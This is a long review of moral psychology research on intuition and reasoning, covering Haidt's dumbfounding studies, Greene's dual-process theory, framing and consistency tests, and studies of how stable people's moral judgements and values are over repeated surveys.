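*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) makes the best-known argument that moral judgement is mostly intuitive. It opens with a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex one night while travelling in France. She is on the pill, and he also uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. Most people who hear the story immediately say that this was wrong and then look for reasons. Some mention inbreeding, until they remember the contraception, and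 others mention emotional harm, although the story rules it out. Many eventually say that they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is.

### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt defines a moral intuition as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in someone's mind, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, but without any awareness of having weighed evidence or drawn a conclusion. Moral reasoning reaches a judgement in steps, at least some of which are conscious. Haidt's model connects intuition and reasoning by six links.

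1. Intuitive judgement: Nora feels at once that Robert behaved badly.
2. Post hoc reasoning: when someone asks her why, she looks for arguments to support the judgement she has already made.
3. Reasoned persuasion: she puts these arguments to another colleague, Paul. If they change his mind, they do so by prompting a new intuition in him, not by the force of their logic.
4. Social persuasion: Paul may also come to condemn Robert simply because people he likes condemn him.
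5. Reasoned judgement: Nora may override her first reaction by logic alone. Haidt expects this to be rare and to happen mainly when the intuition is weak. If it is strong, she may state the reasoned judgement while still feeling the other one.
6. Private reflection: Nora may imagine herself in Robert's place, which can prompt a new intuition that competes with her first.

The first four links form the core of the model. Reasoning therefore does affect moral judgement, but mostly when people argue with one another. Haidt says a person thinking alone usually behaves like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. He presents the model as a plausible alternative to older theories, not an established fact, and much of his evidence comes from research on other kinds of judgement.

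People who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception. Earlier psychologists thought this belief caused the judgement, but Haidt points out that the judgement could equally have caused the belief. In a study with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, he asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Whether watching an act would bother people predicted their judgements better than whether they thought it was harmful.

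### Did people really have no reasons?

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) gave the name "dumbfounding" to holding a moral judgement stubbornly, and with some puzzlement, without reasons to support it. They interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia about Julie and Mark and about a woman who cooks and eats a piece of a human corpse. They also offered the students two dollars to sign a paper selling their souls, with a printed note that the contract was not binding. For comparison, they used a dilemma about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. The experimenter argued against whatever each student said. The share of students who accepted Julie and Mark's behaviour rose from 20 percent at first to 32 percent at the end. In an interview with The Believer, Haidt concluded that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate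 processes".

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) objected that people do have reasons, because they don't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate its claims from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20).

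Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved of the siblings' behaviour. None of those who heard the counterarguments changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, and so appeared dumbfounded. Yet all 21 also said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the conflict, most of the students explained they had felt under pressure or thought they were supposed to assume no harm would follow.

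In a third study, researchers looked among 53 students for people who had no reason to disapprove of the siblings' act because they believed both that it was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when nobody suffers. Only 14 met both conditions, and four of them had disapproved. In later interviews, one of the four said he had only meant to report the prevailing norm, one withdrew her judgement, and one gave up the view that harmless acts are acceptable. The fourth, 1 of the 53 students, kept his judgement without resolving its conflict with his stated beliefs.

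That figure probably understates how often people judge first and find reasons later. The other 39 students held a belief or principle that could justify disapproval, so they could not have counted as dumbfounded, however they had reached their judgements. Someone may come to believe that incest will damage a family because she already feels that incest is wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that anyone who sincerely holds such a belief still has a reason. Both points seem right, since she can have a reason that did not lead her to the judgement.

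The psychologist Cillian McHugh and his colleagues have defended dumbfounding on similar grounds. His doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), points out that the direct evidence for this famous idea had come from a single study. In 2017, his group repeated the interviews and adapted them for a computer, and people admitted having no reason in roughly a sixth to a fifth of responses. *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020) argued that agreeing with a reason on a list doesn't show that a judgement rests on it. The researchers also required people to mention the reason in their own words and, in two of the three studies, to apply it consistently to other cases. Few people met the full standard, and the researchers again found dumbfounding among the rest.

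Their standard is demanding, because a person can accept a principle and still apply it unevenly, as the students in the lottery experiments did. The dispute does establish that the reasons someone lists for a moral judgement are poor evidence of how they reached it. Choice blindness, in which people defend answers they never gave, supports the same conclusion. Whether the judgement itself reveals what the person cares about is a separate question.

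### Greene's two processes

Haidt's model allows intuitions to compete, but it does not explain in detail how people settle the conflict. Joshua Greene, who also worked on the spontaneous giving experiments, has offered an explanation for sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm one person in order to save several. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. According to *Moral judgment as information processing*, a 2015 review, these two cases inspired Greene's theory.

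Greene traces the two answers to different processes. A quick emotional reaction to the thought of pushing someone produces the judgement that it is wrong. Psychologists call this judgement deontological because it seems to rest on duties and rights. Slower, controlled reasoning compares five deaths with one and produces the utilitarian judgement, which favours the best overall result. *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Simpson, 2024) explains Greene's comparison of these processes to a camera's quick automatic mode and flexible manual mode.

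In 2012 Fiery Cushman and Greene suggested a version of this theory in which the emotional reaction works as an absolute demand, which a person cannot weigh against the number of lives at stake. She would then have two moral outlooks and no way of trading one off against the other, rather than a single set of values. Cushman and Greene acknowledged that this was speculative and called for experiments.

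In *On the Wrong Track* (2012), the philosopher Guy Kahane separates two independent claims in Greene's theory: that deontological judgements come from automatic processes, and that utilitarian judgements come from controlled ones. Simpson's evidence mostly supports the second. Across his studies, which had 1,418 participants in total, people who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer gave more utilitarian judgements, and so did people he told to rely on reason. But the instruction may have suggested which answer he expected. And since people who reason well often have better intuitions, a good score on the puzzles doesn't prove that someone deliberated about the dilemma.

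Studies that hurry people's moral judgements have had mixed results. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports experiments in which more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States each answered four trolley-type dilemmas. Neither time pressure nor a mental load changed their judgements. A 2023 paper, *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, interprets the wider literature as evidence that intuition favours deontological judgements when the harm is direct but not when it is a side effect.

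Bago and De Neys tested the second claim more directly in *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), using the two-response design. In more than 70 percent of the cases where a participant's final answer was utilitarian, her first answer was too. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people need to deliberate to reach a utilitarian judgement, but it doesn't settle whether deontological judgements are automatic. Bago and De Neys conclude that a dilemma can prompt both kinds of intuition and that the stronger one usually determines the answer. A person may still feel torn between two outlooks, but they don't correspond neatly to her fast and slow answers.

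### Norms, consequences and reluctance to act

Someone who refuses to push the man in the footbridge dilemma may be following a norm against killing or may simply prefer not to get involved, and the refusal doesn't show which. In 2017, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues addressed this problem by writing four versions of each dilemma. A norm forbids the action in two versions and requires it in the other two. In each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other.

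Their model contains three probabilities. With probability *C*, a person follows the consequences. If she doesn't, she follows the norm with probability *N*. If she follows neither, she does nothing with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*. Her chance of acting in each version is then as follows, with *R* = (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*):

| | Acting does more good | Acting does more harm |
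|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting | *C* + *R* | *R* |
| Norm requires acting | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + *R* | (1 − *C*)*N* + *R* |

Researchers can recover the probabilities by comparing the cells. For example, the two cells in the top row differ by *C*, and the two cells in the right-hand column differ by (1 − *C*)*N*.

Suppose *C* is 0.3, *N* is 0.4 and *I* is 0.5. People then act in 51 percent of standard dilemmas, the kind in the top left cell. If something makes them more passive and raises *I* to 0.8, the figure falls to 38 percent, even though they care about consequences and norms just as much as before. A researcher who used only standard dilemmas would wrongly conclude that they had become less utilitarian. Gawronski and colleagues found something similar when they put people under mental load. The load made people more reluctant to act but did not noticeably change their concern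 for consequences. Some earlier results that were taken to show that utilitarian judgement requires effort may therefore have been due to passivity.

Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin objected in 2020 that reluctance to cause harm by acting is part of what makes a judgement deontological, so the model treats one attitude as two. Nora's inaction expresses a value if she thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but not if she freezes whenever a decision is hard. The model would give her a high *I* in both cases, so the score alone can't show whether she holds that value. The model's probabilities also don't show how a person combines her concerns. A *C* of 0.3 could describe a group in which three people in ten always go by consequences, or one in which everybody sometimes does.

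### Changing the wording and the task

Moral judgements also change with the way experimenters ask for them. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of this research on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment in which half the participants read that throwing a switch would result in one death and doing nothing would result in five. The others read that throwing it would save five people and doing nothing would save one. The two groups answered differently, although the outcomes were the same. The survey also finds that the order of the dilemmas probably matters, especially for difficult ones, although researchers seem to have published positive results more readily. It finds much weaker evidence that disgusting smells or films make people judge more harshly, partly because several attempts to repeat the experiments failed.

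Comparing groups in this way doesn't show how many individuals are inconsistent. If 60 percent of one group approve of an act under the first wording and 40 percent of another group approve under the second, anywhere from 20 to 100 percent of people might change their answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore gave the same people both versions of four kinds of framing. They conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. This conclusion doesn't extend to every moral judgement, since no known wording leads people to approve of murder for fun.

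In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) looked for the moral equivalent of pricing one bet higher while choosing another. In six studies with 719 people, they compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save only a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the cases separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged them side by side. People probably find the number saved hard to judge without another number to compare it with, as with the jobs that the two political candidates promised.

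Separate ratings of two cases don't necessarily show how a person would rank them, however. She may rate a direct killing against other direct killings and an indirect one against other indirect ones, just as she might call a mouse large and an elephant small. Landy and colleagues' other reversals are harder to explain this way. The direct killing came out as morally better more often in a matching task than when people chose between the two cases or rated them. In matching tasks, people typically fill in a missing number that would make two options equally good, which draws attention to numbers. People who reported more faith in their intuitions were also more prone to these reversals. Landy and colleagues conclude that people construct moral judgements at least some of the time, as they do consumer preferences.

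### A consistency test for moral trade-offs

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war that it is certain to win. If it fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die but almost no civilians. If it bombs cities and kills 4 million civilians, the enemy will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. Unlike the trolley cases, this dilemma also allows compromises, in which each civilian killed saves about 1.5 soldiers.

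The researchers treated the options like bundles in a budget experiment. Let *c* be the number of civilians spared and *s* the number of soldiers saved, in millions. In a scenario where the options lie on the line *s* = 6 − 1.5*c*, sparing one more civilian means saving 1.5 fewer soldiers. Each participant answered 21 scenarios, which varied this trade-off and the number of soldiers at risk, under two versions of the story. In the original version, both the soldiers and the civilians were unwilling participants in the war. In the altered version, either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians had supported the war. Half of the participants saw the altered version first. The instructions asked people what they felt was morally right, which might differ from what they thought was right.

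A participant could violate GARP here by sacrificing all 4 million civilians in the first scenario to save 6 million soldiers, but refusing in another scenario to sacrifice 2 million civilians to save 7 million soldiers. In the first, she could have spared 2 million civilians and still saved 3 million soldiers, so she prefers (0, 6) to (2, 3), where the numbers are millions of civilians spared and soldiers saved. In the second, she prefers (2, 0) to (0, 7). If saving more lives is always better, these preferences form a cycle, because she prefers (0, 6) to (2, 3), which is better than (2, 0), which she prefers to (0, 7), which is better than (0, 6).

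Random answers to all 21 scenarios produced a median of 61 violations, and the maximum was 152. Most real participants produced none. These are the results for the story in which nobody was willing:

| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who made compromises | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Participants who switched between the two extremes | 53% | 88% | 0 |
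| Answers drawn from different participants | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Consistent participants with one random slip added | 39% | 76% | 1 |

For the benchmark in the fourth row, Guzmán and colleagues simulated people by taking each answer from a different, randomly chosen participant. These simulated people save more soldiers when each civilian death saves more of them, as the real participants did on average, but their choices are still highly inconsistent. Reacting to the numbers therefore can't alone explain the real participants' consistency. People who gave the same extreme answer every time pass the consistency test automatically, which raises the figure for all participants, but the compromisers did almost as well.

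Compromises were also too common to be slips. About 71 percent of people made at least one compromise across their two sets, and those who did compromised 58 percent of the time when they could.

People also took account of consent. When the soldiers had volunteered, participants spared more civilians, and when the civilians had supported the war, they spared fewer. About 69 percent of participants never favoured the willing side over the unwilling one when they moved between the two stories. To summarize the average answers, Guzmán and colleagues fitted what they call a rightness function:

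*v* = *α*^(1/*σ*) *c*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *α*)^(1/*σ*) *s*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)

Here *α* is the weight on civilians, and *σ* measures how strongly answers respond to the price. They estimated *σ* at about 2 in all three stories. The weight on civilians was 0.61 when nobody was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians supported the war. With *σ* = 2 and the numbers in the first scenario, the formula gives these solutions:

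| | Civilians spared (of 4 million) | Soldiers saved (of 6 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers willing | 2.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Nobody willing | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
| Civilians willing | 1.6 million | 3.7 million |

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a ban on harming the innocent works as an absolute demand. Greene replied that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) answers that no version of his theory explains why the compromises are consistent. The paper attributes the consistency to an unconscious system that assigns a level of rightness to every option and picks the option with the highest level.

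That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Guzmán and colleagues argue that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that satisfy GARP, and that conscious reasoning could not either, because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. But a participant could simply decide to sacrifice half the civilians every time. If *C* civilians and *S* soldiers are at risk, the options lie on *s* = *S*(1 − *c*/*C*), and the product *c* × *s* is largest when *c* is half of *C*. Rounding aside, her answers therefore match those of someone who maximizes *c* × *s*, so they satisfy GARP however many compromises she makes, without her having to keep track of any comparisons.

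This rule cannot explain the whole result. Someone who followed it would save the same share of soldiers no matter how much had to be sacrificed for each one, and would ignore consent, but 78 percent of participants answered the two stories differently. Some participants may still have used this rule or a similar one, and GARP alone can't identify them. The experimenters also didn't rush participants or give them a memory task, so the main reason to call the judgements intuitive is that participants were asked what they felt.

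Guzmán and colleagues also think that people build a new rightness function for each story and then discard it. Another explanation is that people have one lasting view, in which a volunteer's death counts differently from a conscript's. Like Sen's dinner guest, who cared about manners throughout, a person who always cares about consent will weigh the same numbers of lives differently depending on who volunteered.

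This experiment and Landy and colleagues' reversals can both be right because they tested different things. In the war dilemma, people answered one kind of question 42 times in about 15 minutes, with the same two quantities always in view, whereas Landy and colleagues changed the task. People's prices for an unpleasant noise were also orderly relative to one another, even though their starting point was arbitrary. Moral judgements may likewise be orderly when people are asked in one way and still conflict with the judgements they give when asked in another.

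### Intuitions and values

A person can act on a value without going through her reasons each time. Because honesty matters to her, Nora may refuse to cheat a customer without stopping to think. Her refusal would be no better as evidence of her values if she had first recited an argument against fraud, and it might be worse if she made up the argument afterwards.

Quick judgements can also reflect concerns that people state elsewhere. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (2024) describes a task in which people chose quickly between pairs of morally charged items. Their choices matched the moral concerns they had endorsed in a questionnaire, and neither a mental load nor alcohol changed this relationship. One explanation is that people learn their intuitions. The philosopher Lacewing discusses how experience could shape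 them into a kind of expertise, and *Resource rational contractualism* treats many moral rules of thumb as shortcuts to agreements that people would reach if they had time to negotiate. On either view, the thinking that justifies a judgement may have been done long before it, or by other people.

A moral intuition can come from something a person doesn't value, such as the order of the questions or a general reluctance to act. Whether she can explain a judgement doesn't settle whether it reflects her values. A better test is to change one feature of the case at a time and ask her separately which features matter. If her judgement depends on whether someone consented, and she agrees that consent matters, that is good evidence that she values it, however quickly she answered. If her judgement changes when an experimenter replaces a rating scale with a matching task, and she sees no moral difference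 between the two, at least one of her answers reflects the task as well as her values.

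## Surveys that question the same people again

The experiments described so far changed something about the question, such as its wording, the time limit or the task, but in a repeated survey people answer the same question under the same conditions on a later date. Suppose Nora says one Monday that a surgeon must never kill one patient to save five, and says the next Monday that he should. She may have changed her mind, she may never have had a settled view, or one of her answers may have been a slip.

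In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measure how far people's moral judgements stay the same over time. They argue that a change in moral judgement calls for an explanation, such as when someone condemns capital punishment one day and defends it the next, while a change in taste, such as ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, does not.

### The same dilemmas a week later

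One study is based on the answers of 288 people, nearly all of them British, who judged six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could cause one death to save five other people. Participants rated the act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning neither. Only the characters' names changed the second time.

| Act | Correlation | Rating changed | Rating crossed the midpoint |
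|---|---|---|---|
| Smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the group | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to stop a railway car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Kill a fellow hostage so that the others can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Lure a shark away from five swimmers towards one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Kill a patient and use his organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
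| Average | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

The first column gives the test-retest correlation, which compares the same people's answers on the two occasions. It is close to 1 if people who were stricter than others the first time are stricter by the same margin the second time, and 0 if the first answers do not help predict the second. Psychologists often accept 0.7 as adequate, but only by convention.

A correlation is a poor guide to how many people changed their answers. The surgeon's case produced the fewest changes and one of the lowest correlations, probably because nearly everyone condemned the surgeon. When people's answers hardly differ, small changes are enough to change how people rank relative to one another. The same thing happened with the consistency scores in budget experiments.

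Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by an average of 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. These changes were spread across many people, with 54 percent crossing the midpoint on at least one dilemma but only about 5 percent on more than two. Researchers sometimes use a single dilemma to classify someone as utilitarian or not. By Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's figures, about one person in seven would be classified differently a week later.

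People's answers to moral dilemmas, which philosophers design to be hard, seem about as stable as their answers to a questionnaire about general moral concerns. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared the dilemmas with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half of the questionnaire consists of general statements to agree or disagree with, such as that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. In one group of students who answered twice, about five weeks apart, the correlations for the five concerns ranged from 0.68 to 0.82. In an older group who answered a month apart, they ranged from 0.46 to 0.75. The correlations for the dilemmas fall well within this range.

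Rehren also analysed 127 people whose first two surveys were two and a half years apart. Between 44 and 51 percent of their ratings had changed, and 13 to 20 percent had crossed the midpoint. That is about as much change as the dilemmas showed in a week. The comparison is rough because the questions and the people were different. But if people's moral views were steadily drifting, their ratings should have changed far more in two and a half years than in a week. Most of the change seems to be the kind that would show up over any interval.

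An earlier study by Helzer and colleagues, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong set out to improve on, also found a correlation of 0.66. Its participants answered yes or no to five dilemmas, at least eight days apart. The two figures measure different things, so the match does not necessarily mean that the result was replicated. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over all five dilemmas, whereas the figure in the table is an average of six separate correlations. Averages are usually steadier than single answers, so the stability of single answers may differ considerably between the two studies.

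### Did people have reasons to change?

If Nora changes her answer because she has thought of a better argument, she may still have a stable set of values. To find out whether people often changed their answers for this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 of their participants a third time, about a week after the second survey. They expected a change made for a reason to last. But people who had crossed the midpoint between the first and second surveys had about five times the odds of crossing it between the second and third as people who had not. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that changes did not generally persist.

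That conclusion needs a benchmark. About 12 percent of ratings crossed the midpoint between the second and third surveys, and together with the odds this implies that roughly a third of the ratings that had crossed once crossed back. If every change had been a lasting change of mind, almost none would have. Now suppose instead that nobody's views change, and that on each occasion a person independently says "do it" with the same probability *q*. Her first two answers differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). She changes and then changes back with probability

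*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *q*)² = *q*(1 − *q*),

which is exactly half as much, whatever *q* is. So pure noise would send half of the changed answers back, or slightly fewer if some people retreat to the midpoint. A third is closer to that than to zero. Noise therefore looks like the main explanation, though some of the changes may well have lasted.

The other tests support the same conclusion. People who scored high on open-mindedness, on enjoyment of thinking or on puzzles like the bat and ball were not clearly more likely to change their ratings. About 16 percent of participants said they had changed their minds about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, but they accounted for only about a sixth of the changed ratings, and some of them had not changed any rating. Ratings that stayed on the same side were no more likely to become extreme than to become moderate, so people had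 not simply become surer of their views.

### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Asking someone the same question twice can show that their answer changed, but not whether they nearly always give one answer or are always torn between two. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, therefore questioned people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, people decided sixty times which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

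The researchers ran a first study with four details per patient and analysed 19 people, then a second with five details and 52 people. One of the hard pairs in the second study looked like this:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | underweight | obese |

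Participants picked A 53 percent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues measured a person's stability by how often they picked the patient they favored in each pair. People averaged over 99 percent on the three easy pairs and 86 to 88 percent on the three hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 people never varied on any of the six pairs.

These percentages make people look more consistent than they are. Someone who picks A eight times out of ten scores 80 percent, but two of her answers chosen at random will differ 36 percent of the time. The score cannot fall below 50 percent, even for someone who answers by tossing a coin.

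Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. In the second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. On the hard pairs, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice than over answers that matched it. What predicted instability better was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weight *β* that each person gave to each detail, using the formula

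ln[*P*(A) / *P*(B)] = Σ *β*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ),

where *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are the two patients' values for detail *j*. When the sum is near zero, the patients come out almost equal by that person's own weights. Those were the pairs on which people varied most.

A person with stable values can still give different answers when asked the same question twice. Suppose that passing influences, such as tiredness or a distracting phone call, shift each answer by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. If a person's lasting view is two points from the borderline between two answers, her two responses will fall on opposite sides about 4 percent of the time. If it is only half a point away, this will happen about 43 percent of the time, although her values are just as stable. She may also be indifferent between two patients and pick either one, which is compatible with a single unchanging ranking.

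But some people may really have been changing how they decided. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for about 80 percent of pairs. For an imaginary person who followed one fixed rule throughout, the figure was 89 percent, so imperfect fitting explains about half of the disagreement within real people, and the rest is real variation in their answers. Models of two different people made the same prediction for 73 percent of pairs, but comparing this with the 80 percent is unfair because the researchers fitted these models to all of each person's sessions, which included far more choices than a single session.

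*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much the same team, followed 404 people over three to five sessions. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time. Some came to rely on fewer details in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and skipped some of the details. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from the choices alone. Both studies lasted only about two weeks.

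### Personal values and risk attitudes

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asks broader questions than how people would choose between two patients. He asks them to rate how important aims such as security, achievement, tradition and the welfare of others are as guiding principles in their lives. He regards values as lasting standards that people apply across many situations. Studies that have repeated his questionnaires over several years have generally found that people who give a value a higher rating than other people still give it a higher rating later.

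Narrower value questionnaires have given similar results over shorter periods. In *Moralized Rationality*, people's scores for how far they treat reliance on logic and evidence as a moral matter correlated at 0.77 with their scores two to four months later. In *Moral expansiveness short form*, scores for how widely people extend their moral concern correlated at 0.61 over five weeks.

People can change how they rank their own values even when the correlation between two surveys is high, because the correlation compares each person with other people. Suppose everyone rates honesty one point above health in January, and by June everyone's rating of honesty has fallen by two points while their rating of health hasn't changed. For each value, the correlation between the January and June ratings is a perfect 1, yet everyone now rates health above honesty.

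Risk attitudes have the best long-term evidence. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined surveys of 579,114 people who had answered the same questions or done the same tasks at least twice. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, for three kinds of measure:

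| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Are you generally willing to take risks? | 0.61 |
| Reported frequency | How often did you drink alcohol last week? | 0.60 |
| Choice task | How often does a person choose the riskier lottery? | 0.25 |

People's self-ratings are more than twice as reliable as their choices in tasks, which is awkward for an economist who trusts only choices. The usual way to make a test more reliable is to add questions, but most of the choice tasks already had many rounds, while most of the self-ratings were single questions.

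One likely reason is that a self-rating is a kind of average. When Nora says in a survey whether she generally takes risks, she can look back on years of driving, investing and holidays, whereas a lottery task records only how she responds to some unfamiliar bets that afternoon. Bagaïni and colleagues also suggest that the arithmetic in lottery tasks means they partly measure how well people handle numbers. They also suggest that a tightly controlled task may push most people towards similar behaviour, which leaves fewer differences to detect.

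Questionnaire answers may also be stable because people have a stable picture of themselves, even if that picture is wrong. If Nora thinks of herself as cautious, she can tick the same box every year whatever she does in between. The average correlation between self-ratings and choice tasks was only about 0.1 or less. Unreliability explains part of this, but two measures of exactly the same attitude, with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25, should still have a correlation of about √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39. Self-ratings and lottery tasks therefore seem to measure largely different things.

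Stable behaviour can also be a misleading guide to what a person values. Reported smoking had a reliability of 0.91, the highest of any behaviour in the review, but a smoker who has tried to quit six times has not shown that she values smoking.

Choice tasks are sometimes more stable than this. In a small clinical study, *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment*, estimates of risk attitude from lottery choices correlated at about 0.55 between visits, both for patients with depression and for people without it. Combining many measures can also give a much steadier result. Renato Frey and colleagues gave people 39 measures in 2017 and extracted a general factor, a score for what the measures have in common. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, the scores of 109 people correlated at 0.85 over six months,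 a higher correlation than for any of the choice tasks.

### Non-attitudes and averages

Political scientists have argued for sixty years over whether people who give unstable answers nonetheless hold stable opinions. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse examined a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 expected by chance. He proposed that, on an obscure issue, a minority of people hold firm opinions while the rest answer as if tossing a coin. He later called the second group's answers "non-attitudes", a term that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies to people's ratings of AI outputs.

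Critics replied that everyone might have an opinion but report it badly. Both accounts fit Converse's figure of 13 in 20. If 30 percent of people never change sides and 70 percent pick a side at random each time, 30 + 35 = 65 percent will take the same side twice. If everyone has a lasting opinion and reports it correctly 77 percent of the time, the result is also 65 percent, because 0.77² + 0.23² is about 0.65. A third survey wouldn't distinguish between the accounts, since both predict that 47.5 percent of people will take the same side all three times.

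In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many survey questions on one broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable than single answers and predicted votes much better. They became more stable with every question added, until they were almost as stable as people's party loyalty. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most of the instability Converse had found was measurement error.

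The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that each answer is the sum of a lasting attitude and an independent error, and that the questions are parallel, meaning that each reflects the same attitude equally well. If one question has a correlation of *r* across occasions, then a share *r* of the variance in its answers comes from the attitude and 1 − *r* comes from error. Averaging *k* questions leaves the attitude's variance alone and divides the error's by *k*. The correlation of the averages is therefore

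*R* = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.4 and ten questions, *R* = 4/4.6, or about 0.87. The same formula shows why the two figures of 0.66 for moral dilemmas aren't equivalent. If Helzer's five dilemmas had been parallel, a correlation of only 0.28 for single answers would have produced a correlation of 0.66 for the averages. Part of the gap may come from the format, since a yes-or-no answer records less information than a seven-point scale.

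Averaging is a good way to find a stable attitude beneath noisy answers, but a high correlation does not prove that everyone has one. Suppose 40 percent of people hold the same firm view on all ten questions, half of them for and half against, and the other 60 percent answer at random every time. A single question again has a correlation of 0.4. The random answerers' averages fall near the middle while the others' stay at the extremes, so the correlation of the averages is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.06), the same 0.87. To test Converse's account, researchers have to look separately at the people they suspect of guessing, such as those who know little about politics.

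The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but a mood can shift every answer a person gives in one sitting. If a third of the error variance in the first example were shared, ten questions would raise the correlation only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.04), or about 0.63. This matters for unity because if Nora has an ambitious outlook in the morning and an indulgent one at night, ten questions asked on one morning will all reflect the ambitious one. Averaging over many mornings and evenings would give a stable number, but it might describe a compromise between the two outlooks that she never holds.

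Even a perfectly measured attitude is a poor predictor of any single choice. With *r* = 0.4, it accounts for 40 percent of the variance in answers to one question. The other 60 percent may include considered views about that particular question as well as carelessness. A voter who generally favours public spending can have good reasons to oppose a new stadium, and averaging her answers treats that objection as an error. A hospital could know exactly how much weight a doctor gives to dependants and to time on the waiting list, and still be unable to predict which of two closely matched patients she would choose.

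## Studies of self-control and commitment

Much of the change between repeated surveys looked like noise, which goes in both directions, but failures of self-control mostly go one way. In January Nora plans to exercise in March, but when March comes she stays at home. People seldom make the opposite change, planning to stay at home and then exercising.

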